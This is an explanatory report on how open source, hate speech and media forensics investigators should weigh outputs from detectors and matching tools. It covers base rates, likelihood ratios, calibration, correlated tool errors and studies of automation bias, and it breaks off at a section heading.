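# When Investigators Should Trust Algorithmic Outputs: Dividing Work Between Analysts and Machines in Hate Speech, Ethnic Conflict and Media Forensics

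## What do algorithms do in a digital investigation, and what does it mean to trust them well?

An open source investigation is an inquiry built on publicly available material, such as posts, videos and satellite images. Human rights groups, journalists, United Nations missions and prosecutors run these inquiries, often because they cannot reach where the events happened. There can easily be more material than a team can review, so investigators use algorithms to sort posts, recognise weapons, match faces and landscapes, translate messages and look for signs of forgery. Somebody has to decide how far to rely on each output. Engineers and psychologists were studying that decision in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in factories long before anyone used a machine to search a video archive.

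### An archive too large to watch

The Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a legal non-profit, keeps a database of air strikes from the war in Yemen. According to GLAN's *YEMEN Airstrike*, every piece of evidence in it is linked to a strike and to its source. GLAN's partner Mnemonic, which runs the Yemeni Archive and the Syrian Archive, stores conflict footage in bulk because platforms and uploaders often delete such videos quickly. Some of the footage may show cluster munitions, air-dropped bombs that scatter smaller bomblets. In Legal Examiner's *War crimes investigations aided by artificial intelligence*, Yvonne McDermott Rees, a law professor at Swansea University, says an investigator looking for these munitions "could not possibly watch every one of those videos".

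VFRAME, a group that develops computer vision (software that recognises things in images), built a detector, a program that scores an item for a property, here the presence of a particular munition. Real pictures of the weapon were scarce, so the developers trained the program on synthetic (artificially made) images. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, reports that the tool saved time, that experts still had to check the videos it flagged, and that its precision was "still unclear" while benchmarking went on. Meedan's *Using AI to investigate weapons trafficking and human rights violations* reports that VFRAME and Mnemonic detected evidence of cluster munitions in around 1,000 videos in one project. That is a real gain for a small team, but the figure doesn't include how many flags were wrong or how many videos of munitions the program missed.

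The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment (deciding whether an item is worth collecting), collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat the cycle many times. The Yemen archive partly reverses the order, because Mnemonic collected material in bulk before it was searched.

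When collecting an item, an investigator saves it with its web address, the page's source code and any metadata (data about the file, such as the upload time). The investigator also records a hash value, a code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The detector then searches for cluster munitions and flags a set of videos. A lawyer or investigator watches them and decides whether they show the munitions and whether they matter to the case.

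To verify a video, investigators check its source, file and content against one another. They identify the place from landmarks (geolocation) and the time from clues such as shadow length (chronolocation). The Yemeni Archive and Bellingcat, an investigative group, followed these steps after rockets killed 22 people at Aden airport on 30 December 2020. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, they preserved three social media videos that appeared to show a launch from the town of Dhamar, and traced two of the rockets to a police training centre there. In the analysis phase, investigators combine verified items to look for a pattern that no single video could establish, for instance by mapping strikes in time and space.

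A digital investigation ends in a published report or a submission to a court. In 2019 GLAN and Bellingcat brought together investigators, lawyers and journalists to investigate alleged airstrikes in Yemen and publish reports on them. In February and March 2021 the two organisations staged a mock hearing under English law on whether a judge should admit an open source video of a coalition airstrike. The hearing also tested whether a court would accept a Bellingcat investigator as an expert. If a detector had flagged such a video, a judge would learn from the flag only why somebody had opened the file.

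### Four kinds of output

Investigators now use algorithms in nearly all of these phases. *AI for Open Source Investigation* (Torres Sepulveda and Yolum, 2025) collects examples from newsrooms and human rights groups. It helps to sort them by what the analyst has to do with the result.

Analysts use **a ranking** to decide what to look at first. A program can count how often certain names and terms occur in thousands of Telegram messages and put the most promising messages at the top. The analyst has to decide how far down the list to read and what to do about the messages nobody will read.

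**A label or score** is a claim about one item. The *Los Angeles Times* trained a model on the text of local crime records to find discrepancies in how crimes were classified. The analyst has to open the record and check whether the label is correct.

**A candidate match** is a possible identification of a person or place. Landscape matching compares the background of a photograph with satellite maps, and face recognition compares a face with known faces. Many of these searches return the closest available entries even when none is correct, so the analyst must look for differences as carefully as for similarities.

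**Generated text** is a summary, translation or explanation, such as an English digest of a long chat in a language that nobody on the team reads. The analyst has to compare it with the original, or find someone who can. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum would for now keep generative AI mainly to experiments because it is unpredictable, whereas most older machine learning tools give the same output each time for the same input, so another investigator can repeat the analysis. Repeatability helps an outsider audit the work, but a detector can also repeat the same mistake every time. A team facing ten thousand messages in an unfamiliar language can hardly do without machine translation. A workable compromise is to use it to choose which messages go to a human translator, and to quote only the human translation.

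That compromise turns generated text into a ranking. The kind of output depends on how the analyst uses it as much as on the software. BuzzFeed News trained a model on satellite images to look for unidentified prisons in China. Reporters who treat its hits as places to examine are using them as a ranking, but if they printed every hit on a map of prisons, they would be publishing labels, and the same error rate would do far more damage.

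### Terms for measuring a detector

Citizen Evidence Lab's *Guide To Conducting Effective Online Inquiries (Part One)* (2021) describes the searcher's main difficulty as getting as much relevant content as possible (high recall) with as little irrelevant content as possible (high precision). In a hypothetical archive of 10,000 videos, 100 show a cluster munition. If a detector flags 150 videos and 80 of those flags are right, its recall is 80% (80 of the 100 relevant videos) and its precision is about 53% (80 of the 150 flagged videos).

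| Term | Meaning | In the invented archive |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which the detector flags an item | Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 shortens the list and may lose real munitions |
| Base rate | The share of items in a collection that truly have the property | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that truly have the property | 80 of 150, or 53% |
| Recall | The share of items with the property that the detector flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
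| False positive rate | The share of items without the property that the detector flags anyway | 70 of 9,900, or 0.7% |
| Calibrated score | A score that matches observed frequency | Of 50 videos scored at 80%, about 40 show the munition |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the material used to build or test a tool and the material it now judges | Clean synthetic images in training, shaky phone footage in the archive |

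This detector is useful for ranking because it cuts 10,000 videos to 150 and keeps four-fifths of what the team wants. But it is a poor source of labels. Relevant videos are so rare that nearly half its flags are wrong, even with a false positive rate under 1%. Distribution shift is a particular worry with weapons. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum point out that developers have very few training images of a novel weapon, and that its features may differ from those of older weapons. They add that algorithms perform badly in such cases and need extensive human oversight.

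Oversight can take several forms. In *triage*, a machine ranks material to set the order in which people examine it, and people make the findings, as with the Yemen footage. In an *advisor arrangement*, the machine gives its answer before a person makes the final decision. For example, a program rates a recording "probably authentic" and an analyst signs the report. In *independent judgement with tie-break*, an analyst and a program answer the same question, such as whether a post incites violence, without access to each other's answers, and a second analyst settles any disagreement. Under *deferral*, the machine decides the posts for which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person.

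### Trust is a feeling, reliance is something people do

These figures don't measure how people will behave when they use the tool. Much of the field's vocabulary for that behavior comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people work with automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which shows up as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of a machine that could have helped. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that they often arise because nobody considered the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and omissions. An investigator who has opened forty empty flags in a morning may well stop opening them and miss a forty-first that shows a munition. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain in it, which can produce both misuse and disuse.

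*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with cases of people relying on automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take over while the autopilot crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention.

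People's trust in a tool can therefore differ from their reliance on it. An analyst may distrust a translation program but use it anyway because the deadline is tomorrow and nobody in the office reads the language. Her colleague may trust a detector completely but never run it because loading the files takes longer than watching them. Asking them how much they trust these tools would give a misleading picture of how they use them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point about research on AI advice in general, where neither measures of trust nor rates of agreement reveal whether people rely on the advice appropriately. If a tool is right 90% of the time, an analyst who accepts every output will also be right 90% of the time without having shown any ability to catch its errors. Of the 22 studies reviewed in the paper, 20 tested novices, so experienced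 investigators are largely missing from this evidence.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting an algorithm's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the detector flags a video of an ordinary explosion and an analyst files it as a cluster munition strike, the analyst has accepted a wrong output, which is *over-reliance*. Rejecting a correct flag is *under-reliance*. *Automation bias*, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants, or to stop looking once it is there. For example, an analyst might see the flag and skip the second half of the video.

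Lee and See's remedy is trust that matches what the system can do. An analyst's trust should be at the right level overall and change substantially when the system's capability does. It should also be specific to a function and a time, because general trust in a piece of software is too coarse to be much use. A translation program may handle news reports well and militia slang badly, and a detector that worked last year may fail after a new munition appears.

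A suspicious temperament does not seem to solve the problem. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but one result is weak evidence. They are more definite that trust should rest on how the machine has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. For the Yemen detector, that would mean considering its benchmark results on real footage, its training on synthetic images and its intended use as a filter.

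### What an error costs at each stage

A wrong ranking can waste time by putting useless videos at the top, or hide evidence by putting an important video at the bottom. The second error is much harder to notice because nobody opens the file. OHCHR warns that a search for material on rape will mostly return cases of women of reproductive age attacked outside marriage, and may underreport assaults on men and boys, on older women and within marriages. McDermott, Koenig and Murray (2021) likewise argue in *Open Source Information's Blind Spots* that digital searches are more likely to overlook certain crimes, regions and groups. A team can limit the damage by preserving material before ranking it. A better search can later find a video that was overlooked in Mnemonic's archive, but a live post that an investigator never captured may be gone. OHCHR notes that graphic content, often the most valuable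 as proof, is among the most likely to disappear.

A wrong lead does more harm than a wrong ranking, though people can usually recover from it. *Mapping the Use of Open Source Research in UN Human Rights Investigations* (Murray, McDermott and Koenig, 2022) draws on 23 interviews with UN investigators, most of whom valued open sources for "lead evidence", information that proves nothing itself but points to a witness or a place worth visiting. If a machine match sends an investigator to the wrong village, the visit should reveal the mistake. The interviewees also described open source material serving as direct evidence of a violation, and in those cases there may be no further inquiry to catch an error.

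An error in a published finding can harm people outside the team. A false face match can lead investigators to accuse an innocent person of a killing. OHCHR asks for special caution when investigators try to identify someone from human features, and says this work usually needs a trained forensic expert. Wrongly labelling an authentic record "AI-generated" discredits it and gives the perpetrator a reason to dismiss it. OHCHR also tells investigators to record every assumption as an assumption from the start of the search. This advice matters for machine outputs, because a name first recorded as a candidate match can look like an identification in later drafts.

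## What does a flag or a score prove about a single item?

Nearly half the flags in the invented munitions archive were wrong because relevant videos were so rare, and hateful posts can be even rarer. How much a flag proves depends on both the detector and the collection it searched.

### One detector, two collections

A hypothetical hate speech detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. A team runs it on 100,000 posts from a general feed, where 0.29% of posts are hateful, and on 100,000 posts from a few extremist channels, where 30% are.

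| | General feed (0.29% hateful) | Extremist channels (30% hateful) |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 290 | 30,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged (80%) | 232 | 24,000 |
| Other posts | 99,710 | 70,000 |
| Other posts flagged (2%) | about 1,994 | 1,400 |
| All flags | about 2,226 | 25,400 |
| Precision | about 10% | about 94% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the general feed has so many harmless posts that the 2% flagged by mistake far outnumber the 232 correct flags. An analyst who reported every flag from that feed as hate speech would be wrong nine times out of ten.

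Dividing each count by 100,000 turns the table into a formula, which statisticians call Bayes' rule:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For the general feed, that gives 0.00232 ÷ (0.00232 + 0.01994), or about 10%. Base rates also vary between languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates the prevalence of hateful tweets from random samples in each language, and its estimate for English is relatively low. A tool with the same recall and false positive rate in every language would therefore produce a larger share of wrong flags in English than in a language with more hate speech. Searching for one face among millions is an extreme case of the same problem.

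A team can raise the base rate before it runs the detector, for instance by restricting the search to certain channels and dates. This makes the flags more reliable, but the team will miss any relevant items outside the search.

### How far one flag should move a suspicion

Precision describes flagged items as a group. An analyst assessing a single video usually knows something about it already, such as who posted it and whether witnesses describe the same event. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a flag should add to that knowledge. It is the chance that a fake item gets flagged divided by the chance that a real item does.

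A hypothetical deepfake detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, so a flag's likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. The analyst writes the prior suspicion as odds and multiplies by this ratio. A 5% suspicion is odds of 1 to 19, which become 9 to 19, or 9 chances in 28, about 32%. A 50% suspicion is odds of 1 to 1, which become 9 to 1, or 90%.

So the same flag leaves one video probably real and another very probably fake. The prior is a judgement on which two analysts may disagree, but the ratio keeps the tool's contribution separate from their opinions. If the flag was the only reason anyone opened the file, the prior is the base rate of fakes in the archive.

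A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use, so one flag doesn't settle a case. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran a commercial detector from the company Hive on 200 AI-generated images and 200 real photographs. It caught 168 of the AI images and raised no false alarms. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, so a false positive rate of zero would make it infinite, and one flag would be conclusive. But Ali calculates that zero errors in 200 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 1.83%. At that rate the ratio is about 46, and a flag would raise a 1% suspicion that an image is AI-generated to only about 32%.

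### What an unflagged result proves

The hypothetical deepfake detector leaves 10% of fakes and 90% of real videos unflagged, so an unflagged result has a likelihood ratio of one-ninth. It lowers a 50% probability that a video is fake to 10%. This is useful evidence of authenticity as long as the detector's 90% recall holds for the kind of fake in question.

A flag or score often proves little about a single item. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and receipts, and had six image generators produce a counterpart to each. They then asked four general-purpose AI models from late 2025 whether each image was real. None of the models called a real photograph synthetic, so a flag from one of them would deserve attention. But the models caught an average of only 5.9% of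 the images from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. For those images, an unflagged result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.94, which lowers an analyst's suspicion that an image is synthetic only from 50% to 48.5%.

The wording of such a result can make it seem stronger than it is. When GPT-5.1, one of the four models, classified images as real, 96% of its explanations used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artefacts. In an investigator's notes, such a phrase looks like the result of an examination.

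A missing watermark is weak evidence too. Ali submitted 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to OpenAI's own check for SynthID, an invisible mark that some generators embed in their images. The check found the mark in 36. Most of the others dated from before 25 April 2026, when marked images first appeared in the sample. At that detection rate, a missing watermark would lower a 50% suspicion that an image came from GPT-Image-2 to about 45%.

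Even a detector that caught every AI-generated image couldn't establish that a video shows what it is claimed to show. Someone may have staged the scene for a real camera, or attached real footage of one war to a claim about another. Investigators still need to check the source, place and time, whatever the detector's result.

### Why "87% fake" is usually not a probability

A detector that displays "87% fake" is showing a score between 0 and 1 as a percentage. The score is useful for ranking items if fakes tend to score higher than real ones. It is a probability only if it is calibrated, and often it isn't. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. For example, a model may give a 90% chance of rain for days when it rains only 70% of the time.

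Checking calibration requires a set of items whose true status people have established. The tester sorts the items into bins by score, then calculates the average score in each bin and the share of items that are fake. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the average score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high.

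*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the score and the observed rate, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Suppose a test has 100 videos. Sixty score around 90%, and 42 of them (70%) are fake, a gap of 20 points. The other 40 score around 20%, and 10 of them (25%) are fake, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

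A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a detector useful. A program that gave every video the same score, equal to the share of videos that are fake, would have an ECE near zero but couldn't tell fake videos from real ones. Calibration also depends on how common fakes are. If a developer calibrated the scores on a set that was half fake, a score of 87% means an 87% probability that a video from that set is fake. In an archive where 5% of videos are fake, and nothing else differs, the same score means a probability of about 26%.

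Recalibration corrects a model's scores after training. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies, and *isotonic regression* fits a stepped curve that never goes down. Nizri and colleagues report that isotonic regression cut the ECE on the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008 while accuracy stayed at about 80%. The correction takes little computation, but the developer has to fit it on labelled examples, and it holds only for material like those examples.

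Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested how accurate a detector's scores remain when the material changes, and found them furthest from the truth on the fakes it could barely recognise. He took a detector trained to spot face swaps, recalibrated it on six generation methods that it handled well, and applied the fixed correction to images from 21 methods. He measured how well the detector separated fake from real by the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image, where 50% is guessing. The mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.033 for methods where this chance was above 85% and 0.451 for those where it was below 60%.

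About 100 labelled frames from the new method reduced the typical error to between 0.03 and 0.05. Where the detector is close to guessing, though, the corrected scores cluster around the base rate and add no information beyond it. Biswas also found that the correction tended to fail on batches whose scores were closer to 50%, a warning sign that can be checked without labels. His paper is a single-author preprint about face images, 83% of them fake in the main tests, and he withdrew a claim from an earlier version after finding a flaw in how it computed ECE. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) supports the general pattern, reporting an ECE of 0.03 to 0.09 for its detector on most image collections and 0.479 on a degraded, mostly fake one.

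Developers can achieve better figures on familiar data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.014 for a new detector on a standard benchmark. An investigator can't assume that this figure holds for a clip that has passed through three messaging apps.

The confidence a chatbot reports when asked is another kind of score. In the test by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. This is partly because six in seven images were synthetic and the model leaned heavily towards answering "real". Even so, an analyst who relied on its answers at the highest rating in this test would usually have been wrong.

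### When two tools agree

Suppose a second deepfake detector, also with a likelihood ratio of 9, flags the same video. If the two make unrelated errors, the ratios multiply to 81 and a 5% suspicion rises to 81%. If the second tool is the first one sold under another name, the suspicion stays at 32%.

Most pairs of tools fall between these two cases. The correct ratio for a double flag is the share of fakes that both tools flag, divided by the share of real items that both flag. If the tools' errors were unrelated, those shares would be 81% and 1%. If the tools share a weakness, both might flag 84% of fakes and 6% of real videos. The ratio is then 14, and the 5% suspicion rises to 42%.

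According to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), models tend to fail together when their developers used similar datasets or overlapping features, or adapted the same foundation model (a large general model used as a starting point). Buyers often can't tell whether two tools have any of these in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so picking the two best tools may be a poor way to get a second opinion.

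Image detectors often make the same errors. All four AI models tested by Tan and colleagues missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, compared with about 9.9% if their errors had been unrelated. An analyst who starts with a 50% suspicion that an image is synthetic, and treats four "real" verdicts as independent, would lower that suspicion to 9%, but the measured overlap justifies lowering it only to 28%. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), at least 18 of 24 detector set-ups called the same 37% of AI images real.

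Adding more tools may not help either. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, pooled 95 detectors. The pool was right on 86.9% of benchmark videos, 26 percentage points better than the average detector. On home videos shot with phones, it was right 60.7% of the time, only 7 points better than the average detector. The 95 detectors came from 32 designs but only three training datasets, none of which contained home videos shot with phones.

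Some pairs of detectors provide nearly separate evidence. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors of AI-written text that work on different principles on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Almost nobody published AI text then, so practically every flag was a false alarm. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Their misses on AI-written text did overlap somewhat. The researchers excluded a third detector because it came from the same developer as one of the two and missed many of the same texts, and they wrote that including it would "count the same evidence twice".

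Ali makes the best case for using several tools. He ran three image detectors on 2,000 AI images and 2,000 real photographs. Accepting a flag from any one of them caught 95.7% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 20.7% of the photographs. Requiring at least two to agree cut false alarms to 1.7% but lowered recall to 69.5%. This raised the likelihood ratio from under 5 to about 42, so a flag became much stronger evidence that an image was AI-generated. It would have been stronger still if the detectors' errors had been independent, since about 19 photographs would then have been wrongly flagged by two or more detectors, instead of 33. Ali did not test whether one detector with a stricter threshold would have done as well. His real photographs were Flickr uploads from 2004 to 2014 and his AI images were posts on X from 2026, so the detectors may partly have been distinguishing old pictures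 from new ones.

### Testing a tool on the team's own material

A vendor's results apply to the material the vendor used for testing. *HateDay* (2024), which built a dataset to represent one day on Twitter, found that the usual academic tests largely overestimate how well hate speech detectors work on randomly drawn posts. Google's Perspective generally did best, but an open-source classifier performed better on posts from Nigeria.

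A local test needs no programming. The team draws 100 flagged items at random, hides the scores, and asks someone who knows the language and the context to judge each item. Suppose that 90 flags turn out to be right. The best estimate of precision is 90%, but another 100 items would have given a slightly different count. The 95% *Wilson interval* shows how much room to leave: if a team repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With *p* for the share that is right, *n* for the number checked and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

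(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Right out of checked | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The sample has to be random, because the first 100 results usually have the highest scores and the items a team remembers are usually the striking ones. Flagged and unflagged items also need separate samples. In the general feed, a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.7% of posts correctly, so the percentage correct across all posts means very little.

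Measuring recall is harder when the property is rare. The invented hate speech detector leaves about 97,774 posts unflagged, of which 58 are hateful. A random sample of 500 would most likely contain none of them. But finding none is also compatible with up to about 0.7% of the unflagged posts being hateful, which would mean some 700 missed posts and recall of only about 25%. The team can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can also run the detector on hateful posts that local monitors have collected without using it, if those posts resemble other hateful posts.

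Investigators can quickly estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on material made before convincing generators existed. Visokay and colleagues set one detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on human-written benchmark text. On real web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. If recall were 72% throughout, close to what they measured on AI-written English text, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 72 at the 1% rate, 16 on the English-only pages and 2.5 on the bilingual ones. An investigator could test a video detector the same way on older footage from the same region and platform, allowing for changes in phones and compression since then.

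A team should split its results by language and by source. An overall average would have hidden the bilingual pages, and the false positives on web pages clustered within particular sites, apparently because page templates triggered the detector. A hundred posts from one channel are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred, so the Wilson interval will be too narrow.

Test results also need to be broken down by file quality. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who work for the identity-checking company Sumsub, found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that ordinary compression can significantly weaken deepfake detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system of five image detectors, three of which rely on fine traces that compression removes. The images the system misjudged had a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel, against 0.36 for the rest. A team can check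 for this effect by testing original files and forwarded copies separately.

Test items must also be new to the tool. When Visokay and colleagues left out the test sets related to one detector's training data, its measured recall on fully AI-written English text fell from about 90% to about 72%. A team that adjusts a threshold should likewise choose it on one sample and measure the result on another.

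Splitting a sample into groups widens the interval for each group. In the study by Tan and colleagues, lay participants wrongly rejected 35.8% of real photographs overall, with an interval of 33% to 39%. For photographs of household damage the figure was 28.6%, but with only 28 judgements the interval was 15% to 47%, too wide to tell whether those pictures were easier. A team that works in three languages should check about 100 flags in each. If it splits 100 flags among the three, it checks about 33 per language, and 30 right out of 33 gives an interval of 76% to 97%.

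## Do experiments show that people rely too much on automated judgements?

A team that has tested a detector on its own material knows how often the flags are wrong, but not how often its analysts will accept the wrong ones. In experiments, researchers have found that people sometimes rely far too much on automated judgements, but also that they reject good advice. The findings differ partly because researchers count reliance differently.

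### The standard experiment

In the usual design, a participant judges a case alone, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The experimenters know the correct answer for each case, so they can check all three answers against it.

Suppose an analyst and an automated detector separately judge whether the same 100 videos are authentic or fake. The analyst gets 70 right, and the detector gets 80 right.

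| Her first answer | Detector's answer | Videos | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs she accepts, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs she rejects, 8 of 80, or 10%. In 10 of the 14 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the detector's answer, so she may be less biased towards the machine than she looks on these figures.

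In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting only the cases where the person's first answer conflicts with the machine's. By this measure, the analyst accepts wrong advice in 4 of 10 cases and rejects correct advice in 8 of 20. Both rates are 40%, so the apparent bias disappears. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the older measure and ten that used the newer one, so "over-reliance" can mean different things in different papers.

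A high rate of agreement with the machine is poor evidence of bias, because it may just mean that the tool is good or the videos are easy. The analyst's final answer matches the detector's on 86 videos, but she had already reached that answer alone on 70 of them. She switched to the detector's answer on the other 16, and 12 of those switches corrected a mistake.

However, the newer measure counts only cases where the analyst and the detector disagree. If an analyst suspects that a video is fake and the detector wrongly agrees, the measure leaves out the case because her answer doesn't change. She may still have become more confident, or decided not to call the person who filmed it. A two-step experiment can miss this kind of automation bias, which is the kind found among journalists.

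### Journalists with a deepfake detector

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Mississippi built DeFake, a deepfake detector for newsrooms, and tested how reporters would use it. "Dungeons & Deepfakes" borrowed the format of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players decide what to do as a story unfolds. In the study, 24 US journalists faced breaking news stories that depended on a video. The journalists chose how to verify the video and could consult DeFake at any time.

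The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) reports that a few journalists relied too much on a deepfake detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. The journalists in the study started with their usual methods, such as contacting established sources, and tended to use the detector after running into obstacles, including a lack of time. They verified videos more thoroughly when the story had a large social or political impact.

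The team later ran the scenarios with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the impact of the story and an explicit suspicion about the video influenced how people used the tool. The researchers again saw automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Role-play is good at showing the order in which people take steps, which a two-step experiment fixes in advance, but much worse at measuring how often they go wrong. "A few" of 24 people isn't a rate that applies to other newsrooms, the players knew that nothing would really be published, and the researchers were studying their own product. Still, the finding fits a plausible account of how a wrong result gets into print, in which a reporter already has a hunch, the tool's result happens to match it, and the reporter never calls the source.

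### Fingerprint examiners and a computer's candidate list

A harder test involved fingerprint examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. Police can search a crime-scene fingerprint in an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which returns a ranked list of similar prints from a database. An examiner then compares the crime-scene print with each candidate. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, slipped altered lists into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) published the work in a journal as *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*.

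Each examiner received 160 marks, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, making 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last.

Overall, there was no clear sign that examiners missed the match more often when it was lower in the list, as would be expected if they relied on the ranking. They missed it in about 26% of lists whether it came first or last, and slightly more often when it was in between. But they spent more time on the matching print when it came first, and when they made a quick comparison, they were more likely to miss a match lower in the list. Dror and Wertheim caution that this is a correlation, so making examiners take longer might not reduce their errors.

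Examiners also declared 49 false matches, which clustered on the first and second candidates. AFIS puts the most similar prints at the top, so these errors may be due to the prints' similarity rather than their rank. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners picked a wrong print even though the true match was further down the same list. That doesn't rule out similarity as the cause, because an examiner may accept a convincing look-alike wherever it appears. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had marked more than one print in the list as a match, which suggests they clicked by mistake. Excluding those cases leaves only 12 false matches, none of them in a 20-candidate list that contained the true match.

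Two further experiments gave mixed results. In one, the researchers shuffled some lists so that rank no longer followed similarity. Examiners missed more matches in the shuffled lists, and false matches again clustered near the top. The other experiment varied both the order and the similarity scores, and the position of the match had no clear effect on how often examiners missed it or how long they took. A ranking probably affects where experts focus, but there is little evidence that it changes many of their final decisions.

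The effect could be larger in an open source investigation. These examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, whereas an investigator scrolling through the results of a face or landscape search may stop at the first good match. The study's database was also small, at just over 3,000 sets of prints, so it contained few look-alikes. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, examiners wrongly identified a man from a print that closely resembled his. Dror and Wertheim point out that AFIS could find such a close resemblance only because it searched tens of millions of prints.

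### Intelligence and national security

There is much less evidence on intelligence analysts. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) evaluated CISpaces, a program that helps analysts set out evidence and competing hypotheses as a diagram and record where each item came from. Six analysts from the UK and the US watched a ten-minute video demonstration and filled in a questionnaire. They mostly agreed that the program would be useful, although two objected to the time drawing the diagrams would take.

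None of the six analysts used CISpaces on a case, so none of them had a wrong output to accept or reject. The study measures willingness to adopt a tool, which is closer to trust than to reliance. One analyst did describe a familiar error, in which several versions of one piece of information are mistaken for separate pieces. Two detectors with the same training data cause a similar error, because their results look like independent evidence.

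Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries on a national security task. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a suggestion said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most inclined to rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed.

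That curve may matter for a team that introduces a detector with a one-hour briefing, since people with a little familiarity with AI seem most likely to rely on it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity with AI, not skill at recognising aircraft, so an experienced weapons analyst who has never used a detector could fall anywhere on the curve.

### Experts who received wrong advice on purpose

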